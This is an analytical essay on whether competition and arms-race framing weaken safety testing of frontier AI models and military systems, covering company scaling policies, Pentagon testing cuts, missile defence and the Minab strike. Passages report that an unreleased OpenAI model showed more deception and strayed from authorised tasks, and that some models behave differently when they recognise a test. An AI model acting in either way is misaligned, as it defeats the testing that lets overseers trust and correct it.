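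This analysis usefully shows who makes the final decision. But almost any voluntary policy would fail a test of whether it "demands" something, and a policy's wording can't show how a company behaves. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The company must announce any use of the competitor clause, so outsiders should be able to tell when this happens. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August announcements that it was tightening its safeguards.

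### Anthropic's "significant lead"

Anthropic used to make a stronger promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's earlier policy set out the protections models would need at each level of capability, and that the company committed to pausing if it couldn't provide them. That commitment didn't depend on what anyone else did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced an earlier commitment that did not depend on competitors with promises that do. The promises to delay cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

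| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To delay until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
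| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close, and its protection is weak or unknown | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic's stated reason is that the danger to society depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

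Anthropic promises to take more care when its lead is larger, like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It could therefore be less careful if it underestimates its lead.

The two companies also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI has to confirm what a rival has done before it can lower its requirements, so they stay in place if it can't find out. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a lead applies only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close. A rumour about a secret model at another laboratory could therefore free Anthropic from its commitment, but it shouldn't be enough to change OpenAI's safeguards.

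After readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic (2026) stated in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in situations that its promises didn't cover. This only partly replaces the old commitment, because a company under pressure will find it easier to decide against pausing than to break a promise.

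The February revision also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, set public goals for improving safety, and seek outside review of the reports for its most capable models. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the danger from a model but have less assurance that Anthropic will hold it back.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the companies for the pressure they now cite. He argued in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic's policy is partly consistent with this view, since it recommends that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

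### Rival companies and rival countries

Both clauses are about other developers and neither names a country, so either company could apply its clause to a Chinese laboratory or to one in its own country. The early-access programmes are mainly a response to attackers, who include criminals as well as governments. A claim that China is ahead would be weak support for any of these policies without some evidence of what Chinese developers, or people using their models, were doing.

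Commercial and geopolitical pressure can still reinforce each other. Axios reported Anthropic's revision alongside a separate dispute, in which the company refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, although it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

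The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it used the models, which is different from wanting less testing. But the dispute shows how a government that believes it is competing with other countries can increase competition among its suppliers, simply by giving the work to a company that accepts its terms. A developer that insisted on a longer test could lose a contract in the same way.

### Days instead of weeks

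There is less evidence on whether competition has shortened tests. Shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported that some outside testers were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. It linked this to commercial rivalry, as companies race to bring models to market. The testers are well placed to know, but they have an interest in asking for more access. Axios didn't report how many had lost time or compare the same kind of test across several models.

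Testers also faced problems other than a lack of time. They often share a single connection to a model, with a limit on requests, so they run out of requests before they can finish a large test. Newer models score highly on many existing tests, which makes the models hard to tell apart, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, wanted to measure whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. An AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would mean testing a hacking tool on other people's systems.

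Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the tests were short and access was limited because companies let outsiders in voluntarily. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill can't easily complain. This would be a problem even without competitors, but a company in a hurry has more reason to take advantage of it.

OpenAI's framework contains more direct evidence that frequent releases affect testing. The company gave its faster pace as a reason to rely on automated tests, with occasional deeper checks. Every model covered by the framework goes through the automated tests before release, but experts investigate further only if the Safety Advisory Group asks them to. Automated tests are quick and consistent, and may be good enough for most updates, but they are less likely than experts to find a problem that nobody thought to look for. CrowdStrike's tests, for example, missed the mismatch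 over a 21st input field that caused its July 2024 outage.

Testing can be more thorough when it is less frequent. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to run frequent evaluations instead of more thorough ones. Any measure of shortened testing therefore has to include how testers used the time.

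### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has slowed down more than once despite competition. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios reported that the company was also delaying the model's release.

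In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

OpenAI gave up a planned product because of how the model behaved in tests, before customers had used it. This is good evidence that a test can stop a release in a very competitive market. The delay was fairly short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had an unusual reason to be careful, because its models had broken into another company's systems only two months earlier. A developer without such a recent embarrassment might have released the model and promised to fix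 it later. We also can't tell from this decision what OpenAI would do in the situation its competitor clause covers, where a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards.

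## Has the race for military AI weakened weapons testing?

OpenAI judged for itself whether Astra was ready. For major American weapons, a separate Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), checks the claims of the people who develop and buy them. The armed services run most of the tests, using ordinary troops in conditions meant to resemble combat. DOT&E approves the test plans, then tells the defence secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works, but it cannot veto a purchase.

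Congress created the test office in 1983, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 for it. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress trace the decision to scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that did badly in tests. The Army wanted the Sergeant York to stop Soviet attack helicopters that could fire from beyond the range of its older guns. A radar and a computer found targets and aimed the gun, and in a 1982 demonstration the turret reportedly swung towards the spectators. The defence secretary cancelled it in 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, because operational tests showed it couldn't deal with the threat. Congress therefore created the office partly because of a faulty automated defence that the Army had justified by pointing to an adversary's progress.

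Missile interceptors, Patriot batteries and anti-drone lasers are defensive in the same way. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy covers much more, including attack weapons, intelligence work and office software. The targeting software that American forces used before they hit a school in Minab, Iran, was helping them attack. Poor testing of these other systems is only indirect evidence about defensive AI.

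### Interceptors in Alaska

In July 1998, a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, warned Congress that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States with a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to build one, perhaps with little warning. Intelligence agencies had judged in 1995 that no new country could hit the American mainland for at least 15 years. Six weeks after the commission's report, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but its third stage surprised the agencies.

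North Korea didn't test an intercontinental missile until 2017, 19 years after the commission's warning. The delay doesn't prove that the commission inflated the threat, because its five-year estimate started from North Korea's decision to build such a missile, and outsiders couldn't know when that decision was made. Unlike the missile gap of the late 1950s, the North Korean threat eventually became real.

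In 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. President Bill Clinton put off deployment in September 2000, after interceptors had missed in two tests that year. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to have the first interceptors ready in 2004. Six days earlier, an interceptor had failed a test because its kill vehicle, the part that collides with the incoming warhead, didn't separate from its rocket. By then the developers had hit the target in five of eight attempts, but they had used a prototype rocket and had known the targets' paths in advance.

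In April 2004, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned that the US missile defense system would be "largely unproven" when it went on alert. Crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo in Alaska that July. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the test interceptor failed to launch. The version deployed in Alaska first hit a target in September 2006, more than two years after deployment.

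Missile defence is one of the clearer cases of arms-race framing lowering a testing standard, because officials fielded a system before completing its operational testing and cited an adversary's progress as a reason. But Bush had also promised a missile shield during his election campaign, and the attacks of September 2001 had made it harder to argue for delay.

The Missile Defense Agency did the same with a newer kill vehicle, which it began installing in 2008, before the vehicle had hit a target in a test. The vehicle missed in both of its 2010 tests and first hit a target in June 2014. GAO reported in 2013 that the expected cost of testing and repairing this version had risen from $236 million to more than $1.2 billion. Some of that money would have gone to fixing the design anyway, but engineers also had to fix interceptors already in the ground.

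By the end of 2023, the interceptors had hit their targets in roughly 12 of 20 attempts. Defenders of the early deployment argue that a partial shield is better than none, and the arithmetic partly supports them. If each interceptor has a 60 percent chance of hitting, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, four interceptors fired at the same missile will stop it about 97 percent of the time. The Pentagon had 44 interceptors by late 2017, enough to fire four at each of 11 missiles.

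Interceptors of the same design often share the same faults. The problem that kept one in its silo in 2004 might have kept all four there. In the worst case, they all work or all fail together, so firing four has the same 60 percent chance of success as firing one. The true figure is probably between 60 and 97 percent, and only more tests can narrow the range. A president would want to know which end it was nearer to before taking a risk in a crisis.

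Even a 60 percent chance of saving a city is worth a great deal, and early deployment did little direct harm because an interceptor that fails in its silo hurts nobody unless a missile is on its way. Supporters also called the Alaska site a "test bed", where crews could learn while engineers kept testing. An air-defence battery on a busy battlefield is more dangerous because friendly aircraft fly past it every day and it could shoot one down by mistake.

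### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its computer classifies each object and can recommend or carry out an attack. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the plane, but nobody was hurt.

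British investigators found that the computer had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to include a jet coming in to land. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, with no direct link to the headquarters that knew where friendly aircraft were.

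The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. As with benefit fraud, real threats were so rare that even an accurate system could be wrong about a large share of the cases it flagged. Two of the 11 objects the batteries engaged, about 18 percent, were friendly aircraft.

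Patriot's software followed fixed rules and wasn't AI in the modern sense, but its crews, like anyone supervising a fast automated defence, didn't have time to investigate the computer's answer. If they had waited and the object had been a missile, it might have killed them.

The shootdowns are poor evidence that a race leads to less testing. The Board found that the friend-or-foe system had performed badly in many earlier exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Testers had therefore already found at least part of the problem, and more tests would have helped only if somebody had been obliged to act on the results.

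### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He used the phrase "AI arms race" and expected military AI to remain a race for years, "and therefore speed wins".

Hegseth wanted the United States to "build on its lead". He named no rival country and gave no evidence about any rival's progress. He attributed the race's pace to American companies, whose models improve so quickly that the Pentagon's own go out of date. A military that uses year-old software loses the benefit of newer versions, whether or not a rival is gaining on it.

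Hegseth's most striking instruction was to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". The strategy doesn't define alignment, which could mean that an AI system behaves as people intend or that departments agree with each other. If he meant the behaviour of AI, he had settled the benefits agency's calculation in advance, in favour of speed, for every AI system in the Pentagon, from software for planning attacks to a chatbot for three million staff.

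He is probably right about a chatbot that drafts emails, since mistakes do little harm and someone reads the draft before sending it. But he can't know whether he is right about an untested weapon, because tests are partly meant to measure how likely it is to fail.

Hegseth also told officials to "eliminate blockers to" a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, hiring and "test and evaluation and certification". Read literally, this means removing obstacles to testing, perhaps by building more test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so he seems to have counted testing itself among the things that slow the Pentagon down. A speech he gave that month is ambiguous in the same way. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, quotes him as saying that barriers to data sharing,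 testing and contracting were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

A new "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. It can't waive the laws on operational testing, but it can waive the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. That requirement was already weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that officials could waive the review "in cases of urgent military need" and that, according to a 2019 congressional report, no weapon was known to have gone through it.

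Civilian agencies must justify their waivers in writing, but Hegseth's strategy doesn't require the Barrier Removal Board to publish or explain its waivers. The strategy does require officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data to justify the refusal within seven days.

Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a "primary procurement criterion". A month allows some useful testing, especially if staff prepare the tests beforehand. The government's voluntary programme for examining models before release could add another 30 days when a developer takes part. But a month is short for an operational test of a model that will help plan attacks, because testers have to check it within the larger system and with the people who will use it.

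The strategy does encourage one kind of testing. Hegseth called for "continuous field experimentation", in which troops try out AI tools and report back "within days not years". This resembles operational testing because typical users try the tools, and it should quickly expose a tool that is slow or confusing. Field experimentation is much worse at finding rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, troops who use the tool 1,000 times have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it.

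The Pentagon's performance measures may matter as much as its waivers. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast his leading AI projects deploy their systems, and metrics for how much people use AI and how it affects their missions, but he didn't order a count of failures. Monthly reports on speed give project leaders a reason to keep tests short.

### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025, before he signed the strategy, Hegseth ordered the test office to drop any work the law didn't require and to lay off most of its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order.

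| Part of the test office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the original staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while Military Times counted 82 civilians when Hegseth announced the cuts. All of these sources give 30 as the number left after the order, so the office lost 63 to 76 percent of its civilian staff or posts, depending on the starting figure. By January it had regained nearly all of its cyber posts but only one of the 15 it had lost in land warfare.

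The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled them or merged them with others, or because they had finished their tests. Others left because the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. An office with a third of its former staff might make that decision more readily, but the published figures don't show how many programmes left for each reason.

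The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and that they lost access to test data for about two months when the office stopped work on a support contract. They feared that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". These staff aren't neutral, since they had just seen colleagues lose their jobs, but they are best placed to know which tests no one is monitoring. GAO didn't report any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

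The staff were also worried about "middle tier" acquisition, a faster way to buy weapons that skips some of the usual steps. The armed services could use it to avoid operational tests. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such projects, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them.

Defensive systems may be among those that get less scrutiny. The office abolished one directorate for space and missile defence and another for emerging technologies, but created new space and cyber units. Senator Jack Reed called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". At the time, the administration was planning Golden Dome, a much larger missile shield than the one in Alaska.

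### Did the race cause the cuts?

The January 2026 strategy can't have caused cuts that began in May 2025. Hegseth's reasons at the time were cost and speed. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, and said that redundant work at the test office affected the Pentagon's "ability to rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems".

A wish to save money could explain the cuts even if there were no arms race. The letter from Warren and her colleagues cites a Pentagon reply confirming that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was involved in the review that led to the cuts. DOGE was also cutting staff at agencies that have no military adversary.

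The desire for speed is harder to separate from the race, since people who want weapons sooner usually have an enemy in mind. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that waiting for a good weapon endangers troops more than receiving an imperfect one. This is the cost-of-delay argument, and it can be correct. The cuts and the AI strategy may both have come from this belief. If so, talk of an AI race helped him defend a preference he already had.

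GAO's staffing figures also end in January 2026, the month of the strategy, so they can't show its effect. Measuring that effect would require later records, such as a list of tests the Barrier Removal Board had waived or a comparison of how long testers spent on similar systems before and after the strategy.

Hegseth had other ways to speed up testing. In a December 2025 report, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a weapon, test in repeated short rounds and make more use of "digital twins", detailed computer models of a weapon. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter from Warren and her colleagues, the Pentagon had not addressed any of the recommendations by August 2026.

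The letter also complains that the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July. Outsiders relied on these reports to learn how weapons such as the F-35 had performed. Without the reports, they will find it harder to tell whether testing has got worse.

### Lessons from the nuclear arms race

Before Hegseth signed his strategy, Khlaaf and West (2025) warned of something like it in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and argue that AI developers and their allies have used a supposed race with China to replace established safety engineering with looser checks of their own.

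Their main example of good practice comes from an actual arms race, between the United States and the Soviet Union. During that competition, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the American atomic bomb, helped to found modern risk analysis. In this approach, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within the limit. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people. He thought engineers should measure the risk and democratic institutions should decide whether to accept it.

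Engineers still use such limits. Under a common scheme, a protective system at the lowest "safety integrity level" may fail at most 10 percent of the times it's needed, and one at the highest level at most 0.01 percent. A single interceptor in Alaska, with its 40 percent failure rate, wouldn't reach even the lowest level. Four fired together would, but only if their faults were largely independent.

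Khlaaf and West criticise AI companies for testing what a model can do in general. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against requirements for its use rather than certifying vehicles in general. A model that solves puzzles well may still mistake a tractor for a tank. Khlaaf and West also criticise Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI for military use. It chose general capability tests, and a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then replaced it.

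Their technical argument is strong, and it would hold even if nobody were racing, because a general test is poor evidence about a specific weapon. They have less support for the claim that arms-race framing caused the change. They show that people who wanted rapid adoption often invoked China, but they don't compare the tests a programme required before and after someone did so. Starr's limits are also an awkward precedent, because he proposed them for power stations and the military side of the nuclear race was less careful. In 1966, for example, an American bomber broke up over Spain and two of its hydrogen bombs scattered plutonium near a village.

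Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment nevertheless fits their warning closely, because a senior official decided how much risk to accept for a whole class of systems without quantifying it.

### A presidential order to test

In June 2026 President Trump gave national security agencies a more balanced set of instructions in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wanted them to have the most advanced models "without delay", and he complained that earlier administrations had held back AI while competitors used it with little regard for human oversight. But he also ordered several steps on testing:

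- Agencies must carry out "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing.
- The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and must review it every year.
- Officials had 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems, which should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate".
- The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.
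- A plan for new computing centres should include a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money.

The policy for national security systems could fill a large gap, because the budget office's testing rules don't apply to them. Agencies must test these systems but don't yet have a standard for doing so. Trump set no pass mark, and the memorandum doesn't require a system to pass a test before agencies use it.

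Experts disagree about whether this is a retreat. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) concludes that when Trump replaced the Biden administration's memorandum, he dropped its layers of pre-deployment review. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, interprets the new memorandum as requiring tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards. His co-author Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change but doubts that the administration will follow its own rules. Experts can interpret the memorandum so differently partly because Trump left the details to later documents, including a classified annex.

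### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at least 123 children died. A UN mission put the total death toll at 157.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), relays what American officials told reporters about the Pentagon's internal inquiry into a US strike on an Iranian primary school. The school's site had been a military facility years earlier, but satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database. The American command responsible for the strike used Maven,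 a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence.

AI's role in the strike is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a person can approve a bad recommendation without checking it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had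 also delayed a related intelligence review.

Old information can cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American intelligence officers relied on outdated maps and databases. Software may add to the danger by producing targets faster than people can check them. Operational testing could have exposed the reported misunderstanding about Maven. Testers could have put records they knew were outdated into a practice target list and checked whether the software or the staff caught them. If neither did, the command would have learned that each had been depending on the other to catch such errors.

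None of these accounts shows that anyone skipped a test of Maven because of a race. Hegseth had signed his strategy only 50 days before the strike, and the military had been developing Maven since 2017. Bloomberg also blames staffing cuts, including in the office that works to protect civilians. Minab is therefore better evidence of the danger of trusting military AI too much than of the effect of arms-race framing on testing.

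### Lasers and party balloons

Anti-drone weapons are clearly defensive, and Hegseth's orders about them bear more directly on safety checks. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that in February 2026, border officers used a Pentagon laser at Fort Bliss in Texas to shoot down metallic party balloons they had mistaken for a drug cartel's drones. Nobody had coordinated the operation with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport.

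The FAA closed airspace in Texas twice within a month because of anti-drone laser deployments. The Pentagon and the FAA then agreed to test the lasers together in New Mexico (Jaimie Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). They could have held joint tests before anyone fired a laser near an airport.

The lasers may also be doing some good. In September military officials said one had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while drone activity at the border fell by 75 percent, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*. Two weeks is a short period, and smugglers may have moved elsewhere or waited. But if the laser caused most of the drop, a long delay would have let many drones through.

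Later that month Hegseth ordered officials to speed up approvals for anti-drone systems. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes two changes that could save time without reducing testing. A task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments, so reviewers can use what others have learned. Officials will also try to cut software approval times from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that have already passed their tests.

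Another change puts pressure on reviewers. Hegseth, who wrote that "small unmanned systems are the defining threat of our time," told them to treat any delay as an operational risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of the order, dated 5 November, instructed senior officials to record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

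It is reasonable to record the risk of delay. Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and a reviewer who takes six months to complete a form may leave soldiers exposed. But Vincent's account mentions no duty to also record the risk of approving a weapon too soon. Officials in civilian agencies have to explain in writing why they skipped a test, while a military reviewer who insists on one now creates a record of having caused a delay. Under that rule, anyone at Fort Bliss who had asked for time to call the FAA would have had to report the delay as a risk, even though the call might have kept El Paso's airspace open.

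## When does a real threat justify less testing?

A reviewer who delays an anti-drone system may really be leaving soldiers exposed. But a real threat doesn't by itself justify approving a defence early, because the argument for speed has five premises:

1. The adversary is gaining.
2. The gain is dangerous.
3. Deploying the defence sooner would offset the gain.
4. Testing is what slows deployment.
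5. Deploying sooner would prevent more harm than the extra failures would cause.

A defender can sometimes do without the first premise, but arms-race framing depends on it.

### The argument at its strongest

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, published in March 2026, summarises a debate between two teams of Harvard students over whether the Trump administration's AI strategy, including Hegseth's memorandum, was enough to protect national security. The team in favour held that technological inferiority is the worst danger and that moving first is the best deterrent. It argued that if a decisive advantage is within reach, the country should act on an imperfect strategy now rather than wait for a perfect one or for good legislation. Export controls and secure supply chains would hold rivals back in the meantime.

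The argument for less testing is in some ways stronger for a defensive tool than for a national strategy. Every attack the tool stops is a benefit, even if the defender gains no decisive advantage. Money or lives lost to attacks while the tool is being tested can't be recovered. Testers also can't fully predict how an adversary will respond, so some faults will appear only after release, however long testing lasts. The right comparison is with the existing defence, which may be so poor that even a faulty new tool would improve on it.

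The opposing team replied that security requires rules, clear authority and reliable supplies as well as speed. It added that AI makes cyberattacks and weapons easier to build, and that models could improve faster than institutions learn to govern them. Both teams agreed that rapid development was crucial. The organisers assigned the sides, so the debate is useful for its arguments, not as evidence of what the students believed.

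For a single tool, an agency usually has to choose between deploying it now with unknown faults and deploying it a few weeks later with fewer, better understood faults.

### The bombers and missiles that weren't there

In July 1955 the Soviet air force showed off its new long-range bomber, the Bison, at an air display near Moscow. Western observers counted 28, but they had reportedly counted ten twice, because those planes turned round out of sight and flew past again with eight others. American analysts then worked out how many bombers Soviet factories could build and assumed they would build that many. Some forecast as many as 800 bombers by 1960.

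The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers of its own, gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet bomber numbers. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, held hearings on the "bomber gap" in 1956. Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. That July an American U-2 spy plane flew over the Soviet Union for the first time. Photographs of nine bomber bases from early flights showed no Bison bombers. The Soviet Union still had fewer than 200 long-range bombers in the early 1960s.

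The "missile gap" followed almost at once. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, US officials estimated that it could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in his 1960 presidential campaign. American missile makers stood to gain orders, and Khrushchev gained prestige from weapons he didn't have.

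Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of the U-2 photographs, but he couldn't publish them without admitting to the flights. The photographs also covered only part of the Soviet Union, so the Air Force could reply that the missiles were somewhere else. In August 1960 a Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory in one mission than all the U-2 flights had. By late 1961 analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet missiles to a small fraction of the earlier figure.

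The people who gave the highest figures had the most to gain, but that didn't prove them wrong. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, also had an interest in the lower figures that turned out to be closer to the truth. Photographs settled the dispute because they didn't depend on anyone's budget. The analysts' basic mistake was to treat what an adversary could build as a forecast of what it would build, and that mistake is just as easy to make with AI.

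The supposed missile gap between the United States and the Soviet Union took about four years to disprove. Few defenders can wait that long before deciding how much to test, but many have better evidence about the threat they face than Eisenhower did. For example, a bank can count its fraud losses every week.

### Is China racing the United States?

One current story is that China is racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and use it to dominate the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who in 2018 helped to draw the distinction between a race and talk of a race, concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He doesn't deny that Chinese companies compete with American ones.

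Chinese policy gives him some support. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for the technology, doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks. The plan is about using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

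American claims about an AI race with China have also rested on weak evidence before. In 2017, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

There is evidence on the other side too:

- **Policy.** In 2017 China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The following year President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. Abiri also cites a 2025 article in the *People's Daily*, in which the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers.
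- **Companies.** The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI.
- **Capabilities.** In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7 percent. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, and the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China did. The investment figures leave out government money, which may matter more in China.

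Public documents are also a poor guide to secret plans. Abiri points out that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from its public statements and rule changes because its internal debates are closed. A government racing to superintelligence might not announce it. Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't obviously appear to be racing, at least in public.

They also argue that the US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Someone with that goal could sell chips to China and still believe in the race.

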